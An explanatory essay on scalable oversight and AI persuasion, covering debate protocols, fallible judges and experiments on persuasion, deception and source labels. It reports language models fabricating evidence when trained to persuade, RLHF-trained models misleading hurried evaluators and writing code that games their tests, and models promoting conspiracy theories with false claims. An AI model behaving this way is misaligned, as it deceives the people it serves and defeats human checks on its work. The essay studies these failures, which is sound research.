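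A liar can construct a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. He picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. He assumes the claim is true, then supports it with another claim of the same kind. After many repetitions, he either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support almost any conclusion.

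An honest expert often knows an answer from long experience but cannot break it into steps that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments in which a random search would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were false. Such an argument must be either short enough to search or robust, meaning that only many separate mistakes could make its conclusion false. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

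*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes getting around the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

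Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the mistake. In their *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

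In the false argument with 100 steps, arranged in ten groups of ten, Bob gives each group a 10 percent chance of containing the flaw. Alice opens one group, and Bob gives each of its steps a 1 percent chance of being wrong. She picks a step, and a person checks it. The step is almost certainly sound, so Bob's estimate was off by one percentage point and Alice earns almost nothing. His estimates can still imply that the whole argument fails, because he can say that exactly one of the hundred steps is wrong. Alice could profit only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is.

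Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any strategy a dishonest Alice uses, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power whose probabilities she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it, and developers would have to hope that training finds such a Bob.

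An honest Alice faces the opposite problem. If all 100 steps are sound, a dishonest Bob can give exactly the same estimates. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each step, and Alice has no large error to point to. She needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a *stable* argument, whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If each part has at most a probability ε of being different from the truth, stability requires that

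P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For an argument in which all 100 steps must hold, ρ is 100. Suppose instead that Alice argues that most studies of a drug found it effective, and that two thirds of them did. Overturning the majority would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those on her side. In that case ρ is only 4.

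Besides stability, an honest Alice must know the right answer to every smaller claim she raises. The guarantee applies on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The theory also treats people's verdicts on the final claims as correct by definition. Without stability, a dishonest Alice still gains nothing, but an honest one may lose. The method therefore protects the judge from the false 100-step argument by giving up on the true one as well. (In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error in their main theorem, which came from an earlier definition of stability.)

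*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice breaks up her claim as before, and Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. For example, if she says that 50 out of 99 drug studies support her, she loses because a single error could reverse the majority. If Bob can't show this, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument. If Alice were lying about what most of the studies found, at least a quarter of those she counts on her side would be misreported, so Bob would have at least a one in four chance of picking a misreported one.

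When the smaller claims need arguments of their own, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1 in ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With ρ equal to 4 and three levels, that chance is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give a 95 percent chance of catching a lie. If each claim split into 99 smaller ones at every level, checking them all would take nearly a million verdicts. This guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike the earlier one, and honesty is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does.

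Li and colleagues also prove that these rules cannot be improved much. If human verdicts are the only way to test a claim, the judge and Bob together need on the order of ρ^d verdicts. For the argument whose 100 steps must all hold, that means on the order of a hundred checks. This supports what Barnes and Christiano concluded from their debates. It also means that debate is least useful for arguments built like a mathematical proof, where one bad step invalidates the whole argument, and most useful where many pieces of evidence point the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check the mathematical claims and debate for the rest. That does not help with a verbal forecast in which each of ten steps depends on the one before, because the forecast is as fragile as a proof and Lean cannot check it.

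### Judges who make mistakes

A real judge will sometimes get even the final step wrong. Repeated checks can reduce this risk. If each check passes a false claim 40 percent of the time, and the checks are independent, five checks will all pass it only about 1 percent of the time (0.4 to the fifth power).

The calculation fails if the checks share a weakness. Suppose the judge has a blind spot that covers 30 percent of false claims. She accepts those at every check, and accepts other false claims at about 14 percent of checks. Her average is still 40 percent, but a false claim now survives all five checks 30 percent of the time. A persuader who can choose which false claim to make will choose one in the blind spot and succeed every time. An AI system rewarded based on her verdicts could drift towards such claims without anyone intending it, which researchers call *judge hacking*. An opponent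 helps only if he can get the judge to see what she is missing. If he can't, it is easier to convince this judge of such a claim than to refute it.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what a fallible person can guarantee. They consider a single AI system answering a person's questions, with no opposing debater, but a judge in a debate has the same difficulty. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

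1 − c(1 − q)

Zhang and colleagues show that these limits multiply over successive checks even if the checks are not independent. But the limit must hold at every point in the conversation, regardless of what the AI system has said and which claims have already passed. A blind spot breaks this condition because a claim in it that passes the first check is almost certain to pass the second.

One way to meet the condition is to choose checks at random from a complete list. In their example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule, and the organizer lists every requirement it must satisfy, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one, a random check has a 1 percent chance of finding the violation, however cleverly the system answers. The organizer can also follow up on suspicious answers, as long as she keeps a fixed share of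 her checks random.

Such guarantees can require many checks. If the organizer carries out each check correctly 90 percent of the time, she needs more than 300 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent. Every extra check also gives her another opportunity to reject a good schedule by mistake. Even if the AI system always answers properly, the guaranteed minimum chance that a good schedule passes is 59 percent after five checks and practically zero after 300.

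Small checks work better when each one can catch a large share of errors. In another example, a person checks an AI system's multiplication of two large matrices (tables of numbers). Using assumed figures for human reliability, Zhang and colleagues calculate that someone who redoes the whole multiplication could accept a wrong answer up to 6.2 percent of the time. If the person instead runs five quick random tests, each of which catches at least half of wrong answers when done correctly, that maximum falls to 3.3 percent. The guaranteed chance of accepting a right answer also falls slightly, from 94 to 91 percent.

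The person's own reliability, c, is the hardest figure to obtain. It has to hold even against an AI system that words accurate answers so that they are hard to check. An average success rate over many people and tasks does not show that it does, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably.

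## Whether training for persuasion makes arguments less accurate

How much the councillor should care who wrote her two pages depends on how selecting an argument for persuasiveness affects its accuracy. If it mostly takes true premises and good reasoning to persuade people, a consultant who wants to win her over will end up giving her an accurate case, and she can largely ignore his motives. If false premises persuade just as well, his success in persuading her is weak evidence about the bridge.

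Arguments can be inaccurate in three ways. The consultant might report a crack that does not exist (*fabrication*). He might report only real cracks but leave out a load test that the bridge passed (*selective truth*, which produces filtered evidence). Or he might report everything correctly but draw a conclusion the evidence does not support, such as that the bridge will collapse within a year (*bad inference*). Someone who checks each reported fact will catch the invented crack but not the missing load test or the unsupported forecast. Researchers have mostly measured false statements, which are the easiest of the three to count.

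### Political conversations with 19 models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to win them over to one side, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

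To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81 percent of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

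Each model also received one of eight instructions about how to persuade, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. The instruction to give a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

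Participants responded to evidence more than to stories or moral appeals, but the extra evidence that models gave when told to use facts was often wrong. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

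Hackenburg and colleagues also directly tested the effect of selecting replies for persuasiveness. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and slightly lowered the share of accurate claims, by 2.2 percentage points.

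The larger drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI did not publish how it had changed the model's training, so outsiders can't tell whether pressure to persuade caused the drop. Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, though, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations raised its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but did not clearly make it more persuasive.

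Some evidence suggests that the false claims were a by-product of making many claims and not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so someone who only wants to persuade has no reason to remove them.

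In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims, and 16 percent were inaccurate. Participants in those most persuasive conditions, as predicted by the researchers, therefore received roughly three times the average number of accurate claims and seven times the average number of inaccurate ones.

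### Prosecutors trained against an AI juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models purely on how far they moved a listener. They used 1,221 criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The model plays the prosecutor and sees a numbered list of the evidence. A second AI model plays a juror who cannot see the list. The prosecutor makes three speeches, and after each one the juror states a probability of guilt. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward is

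reward = μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of guilt and μ₃ is the probability after the third speech. A neutral juror starts at 50 percent. A stubborn one starts at 10 percent and has instructions to demand overwhelming proof. The prosecutor's instructions include being honest about what it presents, but the reward is the same whether or not it obeys.

After 100 steps of training, both main models could raise a stubborn juror's estimate of the probability of guilt by 86 percentage points. Before training, the smaller model could raise it by 49 points and the larger by 37. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one case, against two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a pub. Neither was in the evidence, and the case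 dates from 1913 or earlier, before surveillance video existed.

By the end of training, 73 percent of games against a neutral juror and nearly all games against a stubborn one contained fabricated evidence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, a judge got better evidence by announcing a stricter standard, but the prosecutor could not lie. When a persuader can invent evidence and the judge can't check it, demanding more proof may lead it to invent more.

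Wei and colleagues looked for the cause in 8,800 games, controlling for how strong each case was. Inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final probability of guilt. Some legitimate strategies, including appeals to logic, were also associated with success. The reward gave the models no reason to avoid dishonesty, though it did not favour dishonesty as such. The trained models also fabricated more than before training when they played roles outside the courtroom, such as a house seller or a nutritionist, and the larger model's fabrications more than doubled.

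At least some of the models' fabrications were probably not deliberate. To test whether the models had learned to lie, the researchers collected fabricated claims from different stages of training, showed the models the evidence list, and asked whether each claim was true. As training went on, the models became more likely to accept the same fabrications as true. They also made more mistakes when asked during a trial than when asked outside one.

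### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues tried two remedies that helped only at first. They gave the models a list of permitted and forbidden strategies, and in some versions first trained them on honest speeches. The models went back to forbidden strategies as training for belief shift continued. Sometimes a model correctly identified a strategy as forbidden in its written reasoning, then used it in its speech anyway. Training the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at that task but barely changed their own behaviour.

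Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted a penalty for each of 11 misleading or coercive strategies that an AI auditor found in the speeches:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3 × (number of these strategies used)

The penalty, combined with the list of rules and example speeches from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced the use of these strategies by 72 percent in the smaller model and about 60 percent in the larger one. It was more effective against coercion than against distortions of fact. It also limited persuasiveness. Training with the penalty increased the juror's belief shift by 31 percent for the smaller model and 48.5 percent for the larger, compared with about 75 and 130 percent in the original training.

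The penalty depends on having an auditor who can see the evidence. Wei and colleagues used the same AI model as juror and auditor. As juror, without the record, it believed inventions that it could identify when it had the record as auditor. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of its verdicts in a sample of 30 games. The juror's instructions also said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had no reason to be suspicious. The experiment is therefore a good model of a councillor who has to take a consultant's assertions on trust, but not of one who has the inspection reports.

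An AI juror may also respond differently from a person, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. A human juror would probably have wondered about the surveillance video. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested a persuasion-trained model on people by showing 835 Americans short texts on ten political issues. A model trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes more than an earlier version trained only on conspiracy websites, but further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments made no detectable difference. They didn't measure accuracy, so their results don't show whether such training makes arguments less accurate.

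### Whether models argue better for what they believe

The case for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested a related idea, that a model argues more persuasively for a position it believes. They asked four models 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer survived rewording, and treated those stable answers as the models' beliefs. The models then argued for both sides before a weaker AI judge. All four were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed, with or without an opponent.

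Yet the arguments that matched the writer's belief seemed to be worse. Carro and colleagues showed GPT-5 pairs of arguments that another AI model had written for opposite sides of the same question. GPT-5 wasn't told which side the writer believed, and it tended to rate the argument against that belief as better, especially for clarity and relevance.

The judge's own opinions might explain both results. It chose the same side of a question about 78 to 86 percent of the time, regardless of who argued for it. If the judge's opinions resembled the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when arguing for what they believed, even with weaker arguments. The experiment also can't show that truth has an advantage, because the questions had no correct answers. When the debaters could choose a side and knew that the judge was likely to disagree with them, they often chose the judge's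 side over their own.

### AI dialogues about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test, because most of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers discussed a theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence they found convincing. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the AI's claims true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false.

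The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the study because of inconsistencies in its data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction was still about 20 percent. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, also found the effect, even when participants thought they were talking to a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found it for theories about health.

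These results could mean that truth persuades, or only that AI models are good at producing evidence for whichever side they argue. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model then argued for or against it. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to lie. A fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

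In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference small enough to be chance. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowering it by 12.9 when it argued against one. In both experiments, participants thought the AI's arguments were stronger when it promoted a theory, and they considered the AI about equally unbiased either way.

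For these participants, being persuaded was on average almost no evidence that the AI was right. Very large changes of mind were more informative. In the first experiment, 16 percent of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If the AI had been equally likely to take either side, a change that large would by itself imply a 70 percent chance that it had argued against the theory.

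The damage was also reversible. After the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level. This is encouraging for people who want persuaders to oppose each other, but these participants were also told which of the two had deceived them.

The fourth experiment used newer models. For three of them, the results were:

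| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

Claude produced the largest rise in belief with the smallest share of false claims, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that false claims are not what makes these conversations persuasive. A fourth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

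Truth did have an advantage in what people were willing to say publicly, perhaps because people are more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than nine points with every model, and none of the increases was clearly more than chance.

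### Misleading people with true statements

In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23 to 6 percent, and the rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its ability to debunk theories hardly changed, so with this instruction it was better at debunking theories than at promoting them, which it had not been before.

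Part of the improvement came from the conversations, about 15 percent of the total, in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its persuasive effect was 64 percent as large as when it was free to lie. It could still use selective truth, by emphasising suggestive facts or leaving out the context that explained them, or bad inference, by placing true statements side by side so that they implied something false. The researchers did not measure how much each contributed.

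The other experiments provide even less evidence about these two defects. Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checker scored each claim separately, so a conversation could get a perfect score and still mislead. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors were supposed to choose evidence that favoured conviction, so presenting the truth selectively was part of the task. The study's auditor was also told not to count unjustified conclusions from real evidence as fabrications.

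*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) comes closest to isolating selective truth. Following Kamenica and Gentzkow, Cheng and You treat persuasion as a choice about which information to reveal, and they use reinforcement learning to train a small model to persuade this way. The trained model became much better at moving an AI listener towards its side. But they measured success by how far the listener moved, which does not show whether the listener's beliefs became more or less accurate.

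To measure bad inference, researchers would need arguments whose premises are true and complete but whose conclusions, according to experts, do not follow. They could then test whether training a model for persuasion makes it produce more of these arguments. None of these experiments did that, although training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers harder for people to spot. The lack of such a test matters most for long forecasts, because a reader can confirm every fact in one and still draw the wrong conclusion.

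## Whether judges notice flaws, and whether knowing the source helps

Checking an argument's merits protects the councillor only if she notices its flaws, and discounting it because of its source protects her only if she discounts by about the right amount. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly on people who were given one argument and had no opposing advocate to help them.

### Checking answers from models trained on approval

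*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

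The training rewards approximated this kind of judgement. For reading, one reward model predicted people's verdicts on similar answers, and another predicted which of two replies users of a public website would prefer. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests.

After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

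| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the likelihood ratio of the evaluators' acceptance was at most 2.4 before training and 1.5 after it, the values it would have had if they had accepted every correct answer. With that reward, the evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of the trained model's answers, more than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin.

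After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to catch. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones looked authoritative. Before training, it might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it defended one answer throughout, quoted selectively from the passage and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect. The programming model began to write more tangled code with fewer separate functions, which led evaluators to rely on tests instead of reading the code. Its wrong programs could then pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they usually failed the first.

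The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the results. An automated detector that uses a model's internal activity did no better. It had found deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs almost perfectly, but on these programs it was close to guessing.

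When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem came from rewarding answers that looked right to a hurried judge. This suggests that checking an argument on its merits is less reliable when its author has practised against the same checks. Judges with more time may do better. The researchers took the correct answers for the reading task from a panel of three to five people who had no time limit, so ordinary readers could have found the flaws.

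### Stronger models

More capable models can write better explanations, which might help a judge see whether an answer is right or might only make her more likely to accept it. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave secondary school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers chose participants who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves.

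Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61 percent of the correct ones and 53 percent of the wrong ones. An explanation defending the answer raised acceptance to 75 percent for correct answers and 58 percent for wrong ones, so it increased trust more when the answer was right. Half of all the answers in the test were correct, compared with 56 percent of the explained answers that participants accepted.

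Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative". Their results give some reason to doubt that the explanations were uninformative. Participants who saw no explanation were the least accurate, at 54 percent, while those who saw the model's full reasoning and those who saw a case for and against the answer each reached 60 percent. But each group had only 25 people judging eight answers each, so chance could account for the difference.

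*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which students first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. The adviser was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. The fifth conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure about, and the adviser always disagreed with the student.

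When the researchers never revealed the correct answers, students adopted the adviser's final answer about as often whether the adviser had always been right before (90 percent of the time) or always wrong (89 percent). They were also no more likely to adopt that final answer if it was true. Correct answers were more persuasive only when students started out confident. In their first conversation, on a question they had felt sure about, an adviser who disagreed with them persuaded them 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. Being persuaded was therefore weak evidence for the adviser's answer when students had some knowledge to test it against, and no evidence when they didn't.

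In a further experiment, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, about 95 percent on average. Its arguments changed the student's mind in 42 percent of conversations, compared with 17 percent when students saw only a one-line message stating its answer. Students did not examine the arguments for long, though. In the first experiment, conversations averaged a little over a minute, and students were not supposed to look anything up.

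People are better at noticing flaws that are visible in the text when they know what to look for. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 Americans a short introduction to logical fallacies and asked them to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. People who were told nothing about who wrote the comments rated the fallacious ones 2.4 out of 5 on average and the sound ones about 3.8. These comments were only a few sentences long, and nobody had selected them for their ability to fool readers. Checking a consultant's report for bad reasoning is harder, but a councillor can get better at it.

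### Labels that name an AI author

People working with AI assistance wrote all the comments in Nahar and colleagues' study, but some participants saw them labeled as written by a human or by an AI. Fallacious comments scored 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label, and 2.40 with no label. The labels hardly affected the scores of sound comments. Compared with no label, the human label made readers more lenient toward fallacious comments, while the AI label made little difference. Readers who saw the human label also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

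This complicates the advice to assess an argument first and then discount it for its source. A reader who knows the source may already have let it influence her view of the reasoning, so a further discount would count the source twice. The language models GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less susceptible than people and gave much the same ratings whatever the label, but they separated sound from fallacious comments less sharply than people who saw no label.

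Labels may matter even less to what people believe. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans were shown a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were not told who wrote it. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed that an AI had written the message.

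The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Messages with the AI label raised it by 1.0 point less than those with the human label and 0.1 points more than those with no label. Both differences were small enough to be chance. The study could have missed a small effect, but the AI label probably didn't reduce the gain by more than about 2 points compared with no label. Ratings of the messages' accuracy didn't clearly differ by label either.

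Other experiments have found that people judge AI sources more harshly. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. In another, people considered the AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

Readers in the study by Gallegos and colleagues did not need to discount the messages heavily. The researchers had corrected the factual errors, and an AI label gives little information about how the argument was chosen. The same model might write a balanced summary for one user and a one-sided appeal for another.

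### Discounts that fade

A judge who worries that knowing the author will bias her could read the argument first and learn who wrote it afterwards. But if the author's name then makes her trust the argument less, that effect may not last. In what psychologists call the *sleeper effect*, people who receive a message along with a reason to doubt it, such as an untrustworthy source, are more persuaded later than at first. The usual explanation is that they remember the message for longer than they remember why they doubted it.

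Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available experiments and found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason to doubt the message had made a strong first impression. It grew more among people able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message.

A conscientious councillor may therefore be especially vulnerable. Suppose she studies a strong report on Monday, learns on Tuesday that a construction firm paid for it, and lowers her estimate. By the time the council votes in the autumn, she may still vividly remember the cracks and the cost figures but have forgotten that the firm paid for the report. She would then have become more confident without any new evidence. Writing down her lowered estimate and the reason for it would help.

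Another approach is to warn people before they read. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) cites an earlier review of 12 studies, which found that people warned before a message were less persuaded than people who were not. The effect was modest, with an average correlation of 0.18. It also measured resistance rather than accuracy, and a warning that makes readers resist sound and unsound arguments equally does not help them tell the two apart.

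### Disclosed conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is more informative than an AI label because it indicates which way the advice is likely to lean. Many professions therefore require advisers to disclose such conflicts. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount advice from a biased adviser less than they should, even when they know about the conflict. It also found that disclosure can make the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect, or may feel entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning.

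Together these can leave the listener worse off than if she had known nothing. Suppose a consultant who keeps quiet about his fee overstates the cost of repairing the bridge by £200,000. If he discloses the fee, he overstates the cost by £500,000, and the councillor subtracts £200,000 to allow for his bias. Her estimate is now £300,000 too high instead of £200,000. An experiment like the one by Gallegos and colleagues can't detect this, because the researchers attached the labels to messages that had already been written.

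Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both motives for exaggeration in a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Other laboratory studies have been more encouraging. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who takes money from a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, and a patient looking for signs of dishonesty will find none.

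Knowing an adviser's track record may be more useful than knowing its interests. When Jones and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every conversation, students adopted the adviser's final answer 95 percent of the time if the adviser had always been right, and 61 percent of the time if it had always been wrong. In the experiment on answers that students had been confident about, the figures were 67 and 21 percent.

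Students still trusted the bad adviser too much. When an adviser is reliably wrong, its advice is evidence for the opposite answer, yet most students in the first experiment agreed with it a fifth time, even though the group rated it as frequently incorrect. Students also thought honest error was about as likely to explain the bad advice as an instruction to mislead, which was the real cause. Such prompt feedback is also rare outside a laboratory; a council that replaces its bridge, for example, never learns whether the old one would have stood.

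### Drug trials and the companies that pay for them

Medicine provides the closest real-world test of whether knowing an argument's source still helps once its merits have been assessed. Trials follow standard designs, reviewers rate their quality with standard checklists, and most reports name the funder. If the ratings captured everything that mattered, two trials with the same rating would deserve the same trust, whoever paid for them.

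*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is a review of 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It was published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50% of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of the sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

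The standard quality ratings did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies scored about the same as other studies on how they assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of and whether they reported outcomes selectively. They scored better on *blinding*, keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A reader who used only these ratings would have had no reason to discount the sponsored studies.

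A careful reader can catch one difference between sponsored studies and others without knowing who paid for them. In six papers that compared studies' conclusions with their results, the two agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others. A mismatch is bad inference, which the reader can correct for by ignoring the conclusion and working from the results.

The rest of the gap has several possible causes, and they call for different responses. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* lists some that Lexchin and colleagues proposed in 2003 and adds a study in which, when doses were unequal, the sponsor's drug usually had the higher one. Companies may also fund trials mainly of drugs that they have good reason to think superior. If so, many of the favourable results are correct and discounting them would be a mistake. An expert can see a weak comparison in the published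 report. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* examined 157 trials published between 2018 and 2020 and found that industry-funded ones more often compared the drug with a placebo or with nothing. But if companies leave disappointing trials unpublished, even an expert can't detect this by reading the published ones carefully.

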